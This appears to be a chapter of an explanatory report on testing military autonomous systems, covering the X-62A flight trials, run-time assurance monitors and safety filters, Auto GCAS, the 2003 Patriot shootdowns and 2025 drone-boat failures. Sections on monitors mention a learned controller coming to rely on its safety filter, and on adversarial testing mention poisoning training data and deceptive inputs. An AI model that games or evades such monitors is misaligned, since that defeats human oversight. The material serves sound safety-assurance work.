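Few military programs have publicly described how they test autonomy. One of the better-documented cases is the X-62A (VISTA), a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. DARPA used it in its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) program, which began in 2019. ACE started with dogfights, or close-range air combat, because human pilots master them before attempting more complicated missions, according to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021).

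In those simulated trials, eight finalists entered programs to fly an F-16, using methods that ranged from hand-written rules to machine learning. The programs' opponents included one another, human fighter pilots, and DARPA software, some of which flew like a cruise missile. In August 2020, the winning program beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

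The team skipped its planned flights on smaller aircraft and went straight to the X-62A. Ryan Hefron, the program manager, said this saved a year or more. Before live flights, developers tested their software in simulation, first alone and then connected to real hardware, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

The first live flights took place in December 2022. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, counted 12 between 1 and 16 December, shared between ACE and its own parallel program. Four ACE developers flew different software from varied starting positions. This was a mixed test, with a real surrogate aircraft and simulated opponents and weapons. Hefron reported no major issues but "some differences" from the simulated results, which he said was to be expected. Breaking Defense reported that developers could change their software after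 a flight, reload it and fly again within hours.

In 2023, the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. Kohler (2024) reported in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, an average of almost 4,800 lines per flight. The pilots began with defensive maneuvers and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the 2,000 feet in just over a second.

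Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disengage the AI at any time but never had to during the dogfights. The team also trained and tested the software to obey flight limits, avoid collisions and follow combat training rules. It did so "in advance of formal verification methods" for such software, according to a program update that DefenseScoop (2024) quoted. The department did not tell DefenseScoop whether the AI had beaten the human pilot.

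Flight tests also changed how developers trained the software. Pilots recommended a rule for how quickly the aircraft should close on an opponent at different ranges, and engineers built it into the training. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* says this immediately improved precision and safety, though Shield AI was one of the developers and was describing its own product.

ACE showed that a team could fly machine-learning software in a fighter with close supervision, but it provided much less evidence about reliability. Even if all 21 flights had been independent trials of unchanged software, 21 successes would support a claim of only about 87 percent reliability at 95 percent confidence. The flights don't support even that claim, because the team was trying to improve the software quickly and changed thousands of lines of code between flights.

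The aircraft also lacked real-world sensors for the AI, and its missions did not include uncooperative opponents. But in April 2026, an AI agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a real T-38 jet, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, a statement from the Air Force Test Pilot School. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports a total of 27 intercepts over eight flights. Earlier flights had used simulated data to study one problem at a time because real sensor data are noisy and incomplete, according to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*. A safety pilot was still aboard for the live-sensor intercepts. If no attempts failed, 27 successes would support a claim of about 89 percent reliability, and only for similar intercepts. Tests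 against jamming or decoys would be a further step.

In another series, test pilot students flew missile-evasion software through more than 100 test points. The Aviationist (2026) quoted the company's claim that this demonstrated "robust sim-to-real transfer". To judge that claim, outsiders would need the simulator's prediction and the flight result for each point, not just the number of points.

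### When evidence survives a software update

Frequent changes like those to the X-62A make it harder to generalize from any one test, as the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) acknowledges. But restarting the trials after every update is often impossible. If the navy updated the patrol boat's software every week and restarted each time, it could never finish the 21 days of continuous trials needed to demonstrate 99.9 percent reliability.

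Old evidence remains useful if engineers can show that a change doesn't affect it. Suppose they change the colors on the operator's map. If the map software runs separately and can't send commands to the rudder, they have little reason to repeat the steering trials, although the operator's screen may need a new test. The guidebook on autonomous systems calls this separation code isolation. It recommends full testing for changes to critical software and limited testing for the rest. This works only if the software is actually isolated. If both programs share a processor and the new map slows it down, the boat may brake late.

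A component's written guarantees can also keep earlier evidence valid when the component is replaced. If a new vessel detector still reports every vessel within 250 meters in two seconds or less, the proof about the steering software remains valid. The engineers have to show that the new detector keeps this guarantee, and run some trials of the whole boat in case the proof left something out.

The effects of retraining a neural network are harder to contain because retraining can change any of the network's outputs. Suppose retraining reduces the detector's errors on 10,000 test photographs from 500 to 400, raising its accuracy from 95 to 96 percent. The new version may have corrected 300 old errors and introduced 200 new ones. If most of the new errors involve kayaks in fog, the update could make the boat more dangerous.

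Regression testing should compare the old and new versions of the software case by case. Testers can run both through the same simulated encounters, examine those where the result changed, and choose some of those to run as live trials. They should also repeat any trial that has exposed a fault. A fixed set of tests becomes less informative as developers adjust the software to pass it, so testers need some new cases each time, including ones the developers haven't seen.

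If the two versions behave almost identically across a wide range of simulated encounters, and the simulator has predicted live results well, testers can reasonably carry over much of the earlier live evidence. If the versions differ in many of those encounters, the count of live trials should restart from zero.

Evidence about a part stays valid longer if the part rarely changes. The X-62A's developers could rewrite their software between flights partly because the safety pilot could disengage the software without relying on it. An automatic monitor could play a similar role on the patrol boat. Evidence about the monitor would still hold after an update to the steering software, provided the update didn't change the sensors, the braking or anything else the monitor relied on.

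## Limiting behavior during operation

The X-62A's safety pilot let engineers fly software that nobody had proved safe. Run-time assurance replaces the safety pilot with a trusted automatic monitor, which checks the system while it operates and switches to a safe fallback when the system nears a limit. Run-time assurance was the fourth goal of the 2015 strategy. By then the Air Force already used one such monitor on its F-16s, though it guards against a human pilot's mistakes.

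### Four components

The Department of Defense strategy describes four kinds of software component, applied here to the invented patrol boat:

| Component | Job | On the patrol boat |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted component | Does the ordinary work without certification for a task this critical. It may learn or adapt. | A neural network chooses the course and speed. |
| Monitor and switch | Compares behavior with known constraints and decides when to take control away, allowing for the time that recovery needs. | A short program compares the distance to the nearest obstacle with the distance the boat needs to stop. |
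| Transition component | Brings the system from the point of failure to a condition that the baseline component can handle. | The boat brakes as hard as it can. |
| Baseline component | Maintains critical functions under limited conditions, using deterministic rules. | The boat holds its position against the current and alerts the operator. |

Every component except the untrusted one needs certification. The transition component matters because the baseline component may work only in a narrow range of conditions. For example, a program that holds the boat still in a current may be useless at full speed.

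With a monitor, engineers have to show that it takes over in time and that the brakes work, whatever the neural network commands, rather than that the network never steers into an obstacle in any situation it may meet. The monitor is small enough to verify with proof techniques that fail on large networks. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that the proof also remains valid when the network changes.

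The proof covers only safety, however. If the network always steered toward the rocks, the monitor would stop the boat every time and the boat would never patrol. Hobbs and colleagues therefore treat run-time assurance as a way to add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

Testers can use the same arrangement before a system enters service. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems describes run-time assurance as a deterministic "wrapper" that lets testers try riskier maneuvers. It also lists the drawbacks: more complicated software, extra computing, and a monitor that itself needs verification and validation.

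### When the monitor must act

Suppose an operator sends the patrol boat outside the harbor, where it heads for an anchored barge at 10 meters per second. The monitor has its own radar. With illustrative numbers, the distance at which it must start braking has four parts:

- 50 meters of required separation.
- 15 meters for sensor error, because the barge may be that much closer than the radar reading.
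- 10 meters that the boat covers during a one-second delay before braking starts.
- 100 meters of braking at 0.5 meters per second every second, from 10² / (2 × 0.5).

The monitor must therefore act at 175 meters, since waiting until 50 meters would be much too late. At 100 meters the boat still complies with the separation rule, but no command can stop it from breaking the rule a few seconds later. Hobbs and colleagues make the same distinction with a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but is no longer in a safe state.

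The one-second delay has to include the time between checks. If the monitor checks the radar twice a second, an obstacle can cross the 175-meter line just after one check and go unnoticed for half a second.

The monitor must act at a greater distance when the obstacle is moving. The boat needs 21 seconds to stop, including the delay, and a vessel approaching at 6 meters per second covers 126 meters in that time, so the monitor must act at 301 meters. If the radar reliably detects small vessels only within 250 meters, the monitor can't guarantee the separation at the boat's current speed, and the navy would have to limit the boat to about 8.3 meters per second. The calculation assumes that the other vessel doesn't speed up. For moving traffic, the fallback must also include the escape rule from the hazard analysis.

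If the radar misses an obstacle, the monitor has no distance to compare and does nothing. Suppose the radar first detects a low, drifting raft at 100 meters. The boat travels 10 meters before it starts braking and hits the raft at about 3 meters per second.

Such misses are less dangerous if the monitor does not share the network's cameras. Suppose the network and the monitor each miss one dangerous obstacle in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will miss about one obstacle in a million. But if they use the same camera and it fails in fog, both could miss close to one in 1,000. Giving the monitor a separate radar helps, but heavy rain may degrade both the camera and the radar.

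### Switching and filtering

The arrangement on the boat, in which a monitor switches from an unverified controller to a backup, is called the simplex architecture. Its designers can work out the point of no return in advance, as in the 175-meter calculation. That may be too difficult for a complicated vehicle, so the monitor can instead simulate the fallback maneuver several times a second and switch when the simulated path comes too close to a limit. Simulation adapts easily to new conditions, such as a heavier load, but its errors grow the further ahead it predicts.

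They also have to decide when the monitor returns control to the network. If it does so as soon as the danger passes, the network may accelerate toward the barge again, and the boat will alternate between full power and full braking, which can wear out the machinery. A "latched" monitor avoids this by keeping control until a separate condition is met, such as a clear path ahead or an operator's approval.

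A filter changes the controller's command only as much as safety requires. One common kind uses a control barrier function, written h, which measures the safety margin. It is positive inside the safe region and zero at the edge. The filter chooses the command closest to the requested one that satisfies:

dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

The function α limits how fast the margin can shrink, and this limit falls to zero as the margin does.

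Suppose a simplified version of the boat has no delay or sensor error, and the filter sets its speed directly. The margin h is the distance d to the barge minus 50 meters, and α(h) is 0.05h. As the boat approaches the barge, the margin shrinks at the boat's speed v, so the condition becomes v ≤ 0.05(d − 50). The boat may travel at up to 10 meters per second when it is 250 meters away, 5 at 150 meters and 1 at 70. At 150 meters, the filter would allow a request for 4 meters per second but reduce a request for 8 to 5.

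Under the same simplifications, a simplex monitor would allow full speed until 150 meters and then brake as hard as possible. The filter slows the boat more gently but starts 100 meters earlier. Engineers could reduce the difference by including the braking distance in h. When Hobbs and colleagues simulated both designs on a simple vehicle, the filters were only slightly more cautious than the monitors.

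The hardest part of designing a filter is usually finding a suitable h. Engineers must show that at every point in the safe region, the vehicle can carry out at least one command that satisfies the condition. In the example, 0.05 is the largest factor that never requires a boat slowing from 10 meters per second to brake harder than it can. With a factor of 0.1, the boat would have to brake twice as hard as it can, so the guarantee would not hold.

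### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The best-documented system of this kind in service is the Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in hard turns or become disoriented, and fly an undamaged jet into the ground. Auto GCAS continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with an onboard terrain database, according to an Air Force account by Shapiro, *Point of Recovery*. When a crash is imminent and the pilot doesn't respond to a warning, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and then returns control to the pilot.

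Like the patrol boat's monitor, the system has to leave room for the recovery itself, so it acts when the predicted recovery path, with a buffer, meets the terrain. The F-16 version uses a single recovery maneuver rather than calculating the best one for each case. Hobbs and colleagues report that pilots trusted the maneuver partly because it matched their training. Engineers can also verify one maneuver much more thoroughly than a large set.

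Auto GCAS's designers ranked three requirements: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions came last because a faulty recovery could itself cause a crash. If the navigation unit failed, for example, the system might roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore stays inactive, leaving the pilot without automatic protection, when a supporting subsystem has failed. It also stays inactive during landing and aerial refueling, and when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the recovery maneuver.

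Engineers made "do not interfere" testable by defining it in terms of time available, meaning how much longer the system could wait before a recovery would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew toward the ground at various speeds and angles, began a recovery when they were no longer comfortable waiting, and then rated their timing and anxiety. From these results, engineers set a threshold of 1.5 seconds, in which a jet at 400 knots covers about 300 meters. They considered an automatic recovery nuisance-free if it began with less time than that remaining, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

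Later designers have kept the idea of waiting until the last moment. In *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025), a suitable recovery path approaches the buffer above the terrain without entering it.

Shapiro reports that before the Air Force fielded Auto GCAS, testers made 103 flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures. Under the formula for trials without failure, this result supports a claim of 99.8 percent reliability at 95 percent confidence, but planned dives by test pilots only approximate the emergencies pilots face in service.

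The Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in September 2014. Within four months it had saved two pilots, one of them during a steep strafing attack, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Published totals since then differ slightly:

- The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots.
- Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, from the maker of the F-16, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots.
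- EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’*, a press report, gives 12 F-16s and three F-22s.

The publishers probably compiled their totals at different times. Counting a save also requires judging what would have happened without the system. The Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science that in two cases over Nevada, pilots who had passed out woke during the automatic recovery and helped complete it. The center credited the system with saving both pilots.

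These totals are strong evidence that Auto GCAS saves lives, but they don't show how often it works. Colonel Pete Mapes, who reviewed the program in 2003, found an earlier accident study unusable because it had no denominators, so he had to obtain flying hours to see the pattern. The totals also leave out flying hours, as well as needless recoveries and any crashes the system failed to prevent. The Air Force Research Laboratory says Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of F-16 deaths from flying into terrain, but the totals can't confirm that figure.

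The record also contains little about harder monitoring problems, such as keeping a boat clear of ferries. A jet avoiding the ground has advantages that the boat lacks: terrain doesn't move, the Air Force can map it in advance, and the jet can nearly always escape by climbing.

### The cost of false alarms

Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot in research on Auto GCAS said a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Pilots would then lose its protection in real emergencies. The designers still gave pilots an off switch, which increased their trust in the system. They also added a mode with smaller buffers for low flying.

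False alarms can outnumber correct ones even when the monitor is accurate, because real emergencies are rare. Suppose one in 1,000 of the patrol boat's encounters would end in a collision without the monitor. The monitor stops the boat in all of these, but also stops it needlessly in 2 percent of the others. In 1,000 encounters, it would make one necessary stop and about 20 needless ones. At 40 encounters a day, the crew would see a needless stop almost daily and a necessary one about every 25 days, and could easily conclude that the monitor was broken.

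Engineers can reduce false alarms by making the monitor act later, but that shrinks the safety margin. The trade-off is harder when conditions vary. If waves halve the boat's braking, the monitor must act at 275 meters instead of 175. A monitor set for the worst waves would intervene 100 meters too early on a calm day. It could instead measure the waves and adjust, but then its proof would also depend on the wave sensor.

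The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how much harm they do. Hobbs and colleagues compare Auto GCAS with an elevator door, where reopening needlessly does little harm but failing to detect a passenger could injure them. On a warship, the harm from false alarms may depend on how the enemy exploits them. An enemy who learns that the ship stops for any floating object could block it with a few cheap decoys, even though the monitor would be working as designed.

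### A filter on a fighter jet

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report what they believe is the first use of a control-barrier method on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. In September 2024 they tested it on the X-62A. Their filter blends the requested command with a backup command, in this case a level turn of 180 degrees. The final command is:

(1 − λ) × requested command + λ × backup command

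The weight λ is close to zero far from a limit and rises to one at the limit, so the pilot's control gradually decreases as the margin shrinks. The filter calculates the margin by simulating the backup maneuver.

A human pilot flew the aircraft and deliberately tried to break the limits, which covered g-forces, altitude, a boundary on the map and combinations of these. The team reports success in all 14 tests over five flights. The aircraft stayed within its altitude and map boundaries, but its measured g-forces briefly exceeded the limit by fractions of a g.

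The overshoots show how a proof that is correct for a model can fail to hold for a real aircraft. In the team's simplified model, the g-force follows the command smoothly and never exceeds it, so capping the command at 4 g guarantees the limit. The real controls are more complicated, and the g-force can briefly exceed the command. A small allowance, such as a cap slightly below 4 g, could fix this.

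Other problems came from the design. The aircraft bounced gently near its altitude limits as the filter counteracted the pilot's inputs toward them. A stronger filter would reduce the bouncing but leave the pilot with less control. Near the altitude floor, the filter also activated earlier than the team wanted. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, and Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on its pitch and angle of attack. Without these limits, the original filter could enforce all its rules and still allow a new hazard.

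The filter needs only a command, regardless of its source, so it could supervise a learned controller in the same way. The pilot's deliberate violations support this because they show that the filter doesn't depend on sensible commands. But they don't show how a learned controller would behave when its commands stop having their usual effect. A controller trained without the filter might respond with increasingly extreme commands.

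Developers can include the filter in training, a method known as shielding. This protects the vehicle while the controller learns by trial and error, but how best to do it was still an open research question when Hobbs and colleagues wrote. The controller may also learn to rely on the filter. A network that always drives at full speed because the filter will brake could be dangerous if the filter fails, so testers should try such a controller in simulation with the filter switched off.

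### What a monitor cannot check

A monitor can enforce a rule only if it can measure whether the system is about to break it. For example, a monitor can measure a boat's separation from other vessels and directly evaluate the temporal logic formula for that rule. No sensor measures what a ferry captain expects, so a monitor cannot enforce a rule that captains should find the boat predictable. Even measurable rules become difficult to enforce when many quantities interact. The Department of Defense guidebook describes defining a safety boundary with many dimensions and checking it in real time as a significant challenge.

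The system also needs a safe fallback. A boat can usually stop, and an airplane can circle, but not for long if it is low on fuel. Fallbacks for different hazards may also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design with separate monitors that handles the most urgent danger first, so an aircraft avoiding the ground might cross a geographic boundary. A patrol boat avoiding a ferry could run into shallow water. Combining the monitors could produce a better maneuver, but it would cost more and make the trusted part of the system harder to verify.

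Weapons raise a more basic problem. Run-time assurance lets engineers verify a monitor instead of the system it checks, but this helps only when checking a decision is simpler than making it. Suppose the navy arms the boat and uses a neural network to distinguish hostile speedboats from fishing boats. To catch the network's mistakes, the monitor would need its own reliable way of telling them apart, and engineers can't reduce that to a formula as they can with stopping distance. If the monitor is a second neural network, engineers must verify that one too, and it may make the same mistakes if it was trained on similar photographs.

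A monitor could still enforce some limits on the weapon. With a clock and a trusted position sensor, it could block firing outside a set time or area. This would help meet the directive's requirement that engagements stay within the commander's intended limits. The monitor could also block shots toward the ferry dock. Withholding fire is a simple fallback, but it may be unsafe if the boat is defending a crewed ship. The safety of a fishing boat inside the permitted area would still depend on the neural network classifying it correctly.

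## Testing with real users under realistic conditions

When no monitor can check a decision, safety depends on the software that makes it and the people who supervise that software. Operational testing evaluates the software and its supervisors together. The Department of Defense's December 2024 manual explains how to do this for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, and does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI.

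### From planning to reporting

The manual covers planning, preparation, execution, analysis and reporting, but almost all the AI-specific material is in planning and execution. Analysis and reporting get one sentence each, which refers testers to the department's general rules. The manual sets no pass marks, so thresholds such as a minimum detection rate have to come from the program's own requirements.

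Planners start by assessing the risks to users and missions, which helps determine how much testing the system needs. The test strategy must include data cards and model cards, which are short documents. A data card records where a dataset came from and how people collected and labeled it. A model card records what a model is for, how it performed in various conditions, and its limitations. A tester reading the data card for the invented patrol boat might learn, before anyone has paid for a trial, that every photograph came from one harbor in summer.

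The detailed plan must state when and how often developers train the model, including whether they train it during the test. Retraining partway through could make earlier results out of date. The plan must also distinguish real data from synthetic data and prioritize conditions that could push the system outside its expected limits.

Testers hold a readiness review before the trial. During the trial, they automate what they can, record unexpected behavior, and collect data on how well the system perceives its surroundings, processes the information, and carries out its task. Measuring these separately helps them find the cause of a failure. For example, if an autonomous boat passes too close to a kayak, they can find out whether the camera missed the kayak, the software misjudged the kayak's course, or the boat turned too slowly.

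### Why one dataset stays hidden

The Department of Defense manual describes four datasets, and testers withhold only one of them, the independent test set, from developers. Developers and testers both use the ordinary test set so that they measure the model in the same way. A later instruction to withhold "the test datasets" is not entirely consistent with this, but it presumably refers to the independent ones.

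Secrecy matters because developers can raise a score without improving the model. Suppose the detector misses boats in 100 of 2,000 hidden photographs, and the testers give those 100 to the developers, who add them to the training data. The next version may get all 2,000 right but be no better at finding boats in other photographs.

The testers then need new photographs, which is one reason to enlarge the independent set. The reasons given in the manual are to cover more of the conditions in service and to make the results statistically meaningful. Suppose the set has only 40 photographs of kayaks in fog, and the detector finds 36 of the kayaks. The detection rate is 90 percent, but its standard error is about 4.7 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be below 80 percent. With 400 such photographs and the same detection rate, the standard error would be 1.5 points.

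The manual suggests two ways to check whether test data are adequate. Testers can measure how much the test data differ from the training data, and they can check whether the test data include combinations that occur in operations, such as fog and a small boat. They need both checks, because a set of very unusual photographs would differ greatly from the training data but include few of those combinations.

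### A good detector on a boat that fails

After testing the model alone, testers have to evaluate it again inside the complete system. Engineers may have compressed the model to fit the boat's computer, which can change its outputs. Other components and people also act on those outputs.

Two common measures of a detector are recall, the share of real cases it finds, and precision, the share of its reports that are correct. Suppose the patrol boat must also report small boats that enter a restricted area at night, so a crewed launch can intercept them. The navy wants the launch to reach 80 percent of them in time. On the test set, the detector finds 950 of 1,000 small boats and wrongly reports 40 of 1,000 other objects, such as buoys and breaking waves. Its recall is 95 percent and its precision is 950/990, or 96 percent.

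In the harbor, 20 small boats enter the area each night, and the camera also picks up 2,000 other objects. At the same error rate of 4 percent, those objects cause 80 false alarms. Spray on the lens reduces recall to 85 percent, so there are 17 correct alerts. Precision falls to 17 of 97 alerts, or 18 percent, mainly because boats are much rarer than in the test set.

The operator gets an alert about every five minutes through an eight-hour night, and most are false. Suppose trials show that the operator acts in time on only 70 percent of the correct alerts. The table compares this with a stricter setting, where the detector needs stronger evidence to report a boat. All the figures are illustrative.

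| | Original setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Small boats detected, out of 20 | 17 (85%) | 16 (80%) |
| False alarms per night | 80 | 10 |
| Precision | 18% | 62% |
| Correct alerts that the operator acts on in time | 70% | 95% |
| Of those, boats that the launch reaches in time | 90% | 90% |
| Small boats intercepted | 54% | 68% |

The stricter setting has lower recall but intercepts more boats, because the operator can keep up with the alarms. It still falls short of the navy's 80 percent target. To reach it, engineers would have to raise recall in the harbor to about 94 percent without adding false alarms. They could not have worked this out from photographs alone, because measuring the operator's response rates requires trials with operators.

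### Measuring the crew and the machine together

The Department of Defense manual calls for evidence on whether users can predict and interpret the system's behavior, including when it leaves its expected limits, and whether they can recognize and react to unexpected behavior. It also lists workload, which it defines as how much work the system can handle. Human-factors specialists normally use the term for the demands on the person, which the manual covers elsewhere by calling for cognitive and physiological assessments of operators.

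Testers can ask operators to rate their effort, or give them a small second task, such as answering radio calls. If operators answer more slowly when the harbor gets busy, supervising the boat is taking more of their attention.

Testers need to count reliance, meaning what operators do with the machine's output, separately for correct and incorrect output. If an autonomous boat identifies vessels correctly 95 percent of the time, an operator who accepts every identification will also be right 95 percent of the time but will catch none of the errors.

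Operators' trust in a machine is calibrated if they believe it to be as reliable as it actually is in the conditions at hand. The Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems lists calibrated trust among the things to test during development, to avoid expensive rework. Testers can measure it by asking operators how likely each identification is to be correct and comparing their answers with the results. If operators say 95 percent in all weather, but the boat's identifications are correct 98 percent of the time in clear weather and 70 percent in fog, they trust it far too much in fog.

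The average time to intervene can be misleading. Suppose a fault has stopped the boat in the path of a ferry that is 120 meters away and approaching at 6 meters per second. The ferry will arrive in 20 seconds, so if the boat needs eight seconds to get clear, the operator has 12 seconds to notice and act. If one operator in ten takes longer than that, one such emergency in ten ends in a collision, even if the average response time is eight seconds.

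Faults are rare. A boat that makes a mistake in 5 percent of encounters will make only about ten mistakes in 200 encounters, so testers often have to plant faults on purpose. Operators who expect a planted fault probably watch more closely than sailors in the third month of routine patrols. Trials therefore need long quiet periods, which are expensive and produce few events to measure.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

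During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air and missile defense system shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. The Defense Science Board (2005) nevertheless judged Patriot's missile defense a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none did any damage. But coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each hostile missile. The Board found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. That approach suited heavy missile attacks better than airspace with many friendly aircraft and few missiles.

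Hawley, an Army psychologist, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. His paper *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower in the atmosphere, where many more objects can be confused with missiles.

In the first shootdown, the software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The preset criteria were very broad, covering missiles from around the world, according to an article on the Australian Army site The Cove. The Patriot crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer. However, the Tornado's equipment had probably lost power, though it seemed to the Tornado's crew to be working, according to FlightGlobal (2004). The Patriot battery was also operating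 "autonomously", meaning alone, for reasons related to its communications equipment, so its crew had little information for questioning the classification.

US Central Command attributed the shootdown to failed equipment on the Tornado. It found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules and without negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board put more weight on Patriot. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Military Aircraft Accident Summary* lists factors including the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, crew training and the battery's isolation. The two accounts are compatible, since the equipment failure removed one protection against a mistaken attack and the other factors meant there was no second one.

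Commanders then wanted a second look before each launch, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby while the software stayed in automatic mode. Soon afterward, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. According to Hawley, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the software was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no missile to hit, and the interceptor's seeker locked on to the F/A-18. Hawley doubts the crew knew they had engaged an aircraft. The new safeguard gave an order to prepare the same effect as an order to fire, and a rehearsal with real crews might have exposed this.

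Problems had already appeared in exercises and tests. The Defense Science Board wrote that the electronic identification system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and it was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Hawley reports that similar incidents had occurred in operational tests before the war, and that he had warned about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. He is describing his own foresight, but the Board's finding about the exercises does not depend on his account. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of their skills in tracking aircraft had declined.

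Testers could hardly have measured how often Patriot would hit a friendly aircraft. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, and showing that the rate is that low would take about 60,000 flights without a shootdown. But testers can look for the causes of such shootdowns with far fewer flights by filling a simulator with friendly aircraft. In 2005 the operational test office, DOT&E, wrote that evaluating a Patriot battalion required simulators loaded with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft.

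The Board recommended more oversight and control by operators. Hawley also wants crews to question the software, but he thinks people are very poor at watching an automatic system for hours and then intervening correctly. An Army general described the problem to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". By 2017 the Army had added incidents like those of 2003 to its training without making it much longer. Hawley reports that crews still made similar mistakes in tests of new software, particularly when events didn't go as planned. This is a good reason for testers to include events that the crew has not rehearsed.

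### Adding an enemy

Patriot's crews had to deal with faults and confusion, but an enemy can also cause such problems deliberately. The Department of Defense manual requires live fire testers to try corrupting training data, presenting deceptive input and "interrogation", which means querying a system to obtain information. For example, an enemy might send differently painted boats past the patrol boat and note which ones it reports. The manual also lists "extraction", but defines it as retrieving information from data using AI, which sounds more like ordinary data processing than an attack. Security researchers usually use the word for stealing a model or its training data.

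Testers can find weaknesses without imitating a particular enemy. In fuzz testing, they send the system large numbers of random or unexpected inputs. In differential testing, they give similar programs the same input and investigate any differences in the outputs.

Cyber testing covers everything connected to the model, such as the patrol boat's radio link and the computer that installs its updates. In early 2026 the department issued a manual for cyber testing all its systems during development (Jamison, 2026, *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*). A successful attack in a test is strong evidence of a particular weakness, but a failed attack is weaker evidence of security because a real enemy may have more time and use methods the testers didn't consider.

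### Failures in the drone boat trials

The Navy's trials of uncrewed boats in 2025 went wrong several times even without an enemy. Most of the details come from journalists' sources rather than published test reports.

In May, the Navy tried to launch 30 boats running Anduril's Lattice software. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, which made them a hazard to other vessels. Crews were still towing them to shore at nine the next morning. A follow-up report included warnings from four sailors, though the Navy said the exercise was handled safely. The Wall Street Journal reported this, as quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*.

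On 23 June, an uncrewed boat being towed in a California harbor accelerated and capsized a support boat, whose captain had to be rescued. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* reports that a Navy spokesperson said an "inadvertent command" had started the engine. The spokesperson did not answer when asked whether the command came from a person or a technical fault.

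In July, a boat stalled during a test off California. While officials worked on the software, a second boat hit it and vaulted over its deck. Reuters obtained videos of the collision between the boats, which were built by Saronic and BlackSea. An unnamed person with direct knowledge blamed this accident and the one in June on software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and separate autonomy software. The Navy and both builders declined to comment.

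In May and July, boats that had stopped became obstacles, the same danger the hazard analysis found for the patrol boat. A trial with one boat on an empty bay would not reveal it.

Anduril has defended such failures as the purpose of testing. The company said "we do fail … a lot" and that large trials combining different systems are the right place for faults to appear, according to Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. It said a software fault had left several boats needing a tow, and that engineers had fixed it before testing resumed. After two of its Altius drones crashed in Air Force tests in November 2025, one from 8,000 feet, its spokesperson called test failures "natural – and intentional", according to Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*.

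This is a reasonable defense of testing during development. A program that never fails a test is probably running easy ones, and it is better to find a fault in a test off California than in a war. The defense is weaker for Altius, which was already on sale. Anduril had described it as ready for battle and said it had sent hundreds to Ukraine. The company also called the crashes isolated examples among hundreds of tests, but Reuters could not find out how many Altius test flights had failed, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate. The defense also doesn't excuse the June accident, which put a boat's captain in the water, because testers can look for software faults without endangering people.

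In July 2026, a BlackSea boat of the type involved in the collision struck a decommissioned assault ship during a naval exercise, and its explosive charge worked as designed, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (2026). This was a single success against an empty, defenseless ship. The article also describes the Navy unit as "driving" the boat, so the result provides little evidence about whether the autonomy software has improved since 2025.

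## Deciding whether the evidence is enough to field the system

Tests never remove every doubt about an autonomous system, so an official has to decide whether to use it anyway. The official can approve the system, reject it, ask for more tests, or approve it for fewer tasks than the program wanted. Test results alone can't determine this choice, because the official must also judge how much risk is worth taking.

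### Accepting the remaining risk

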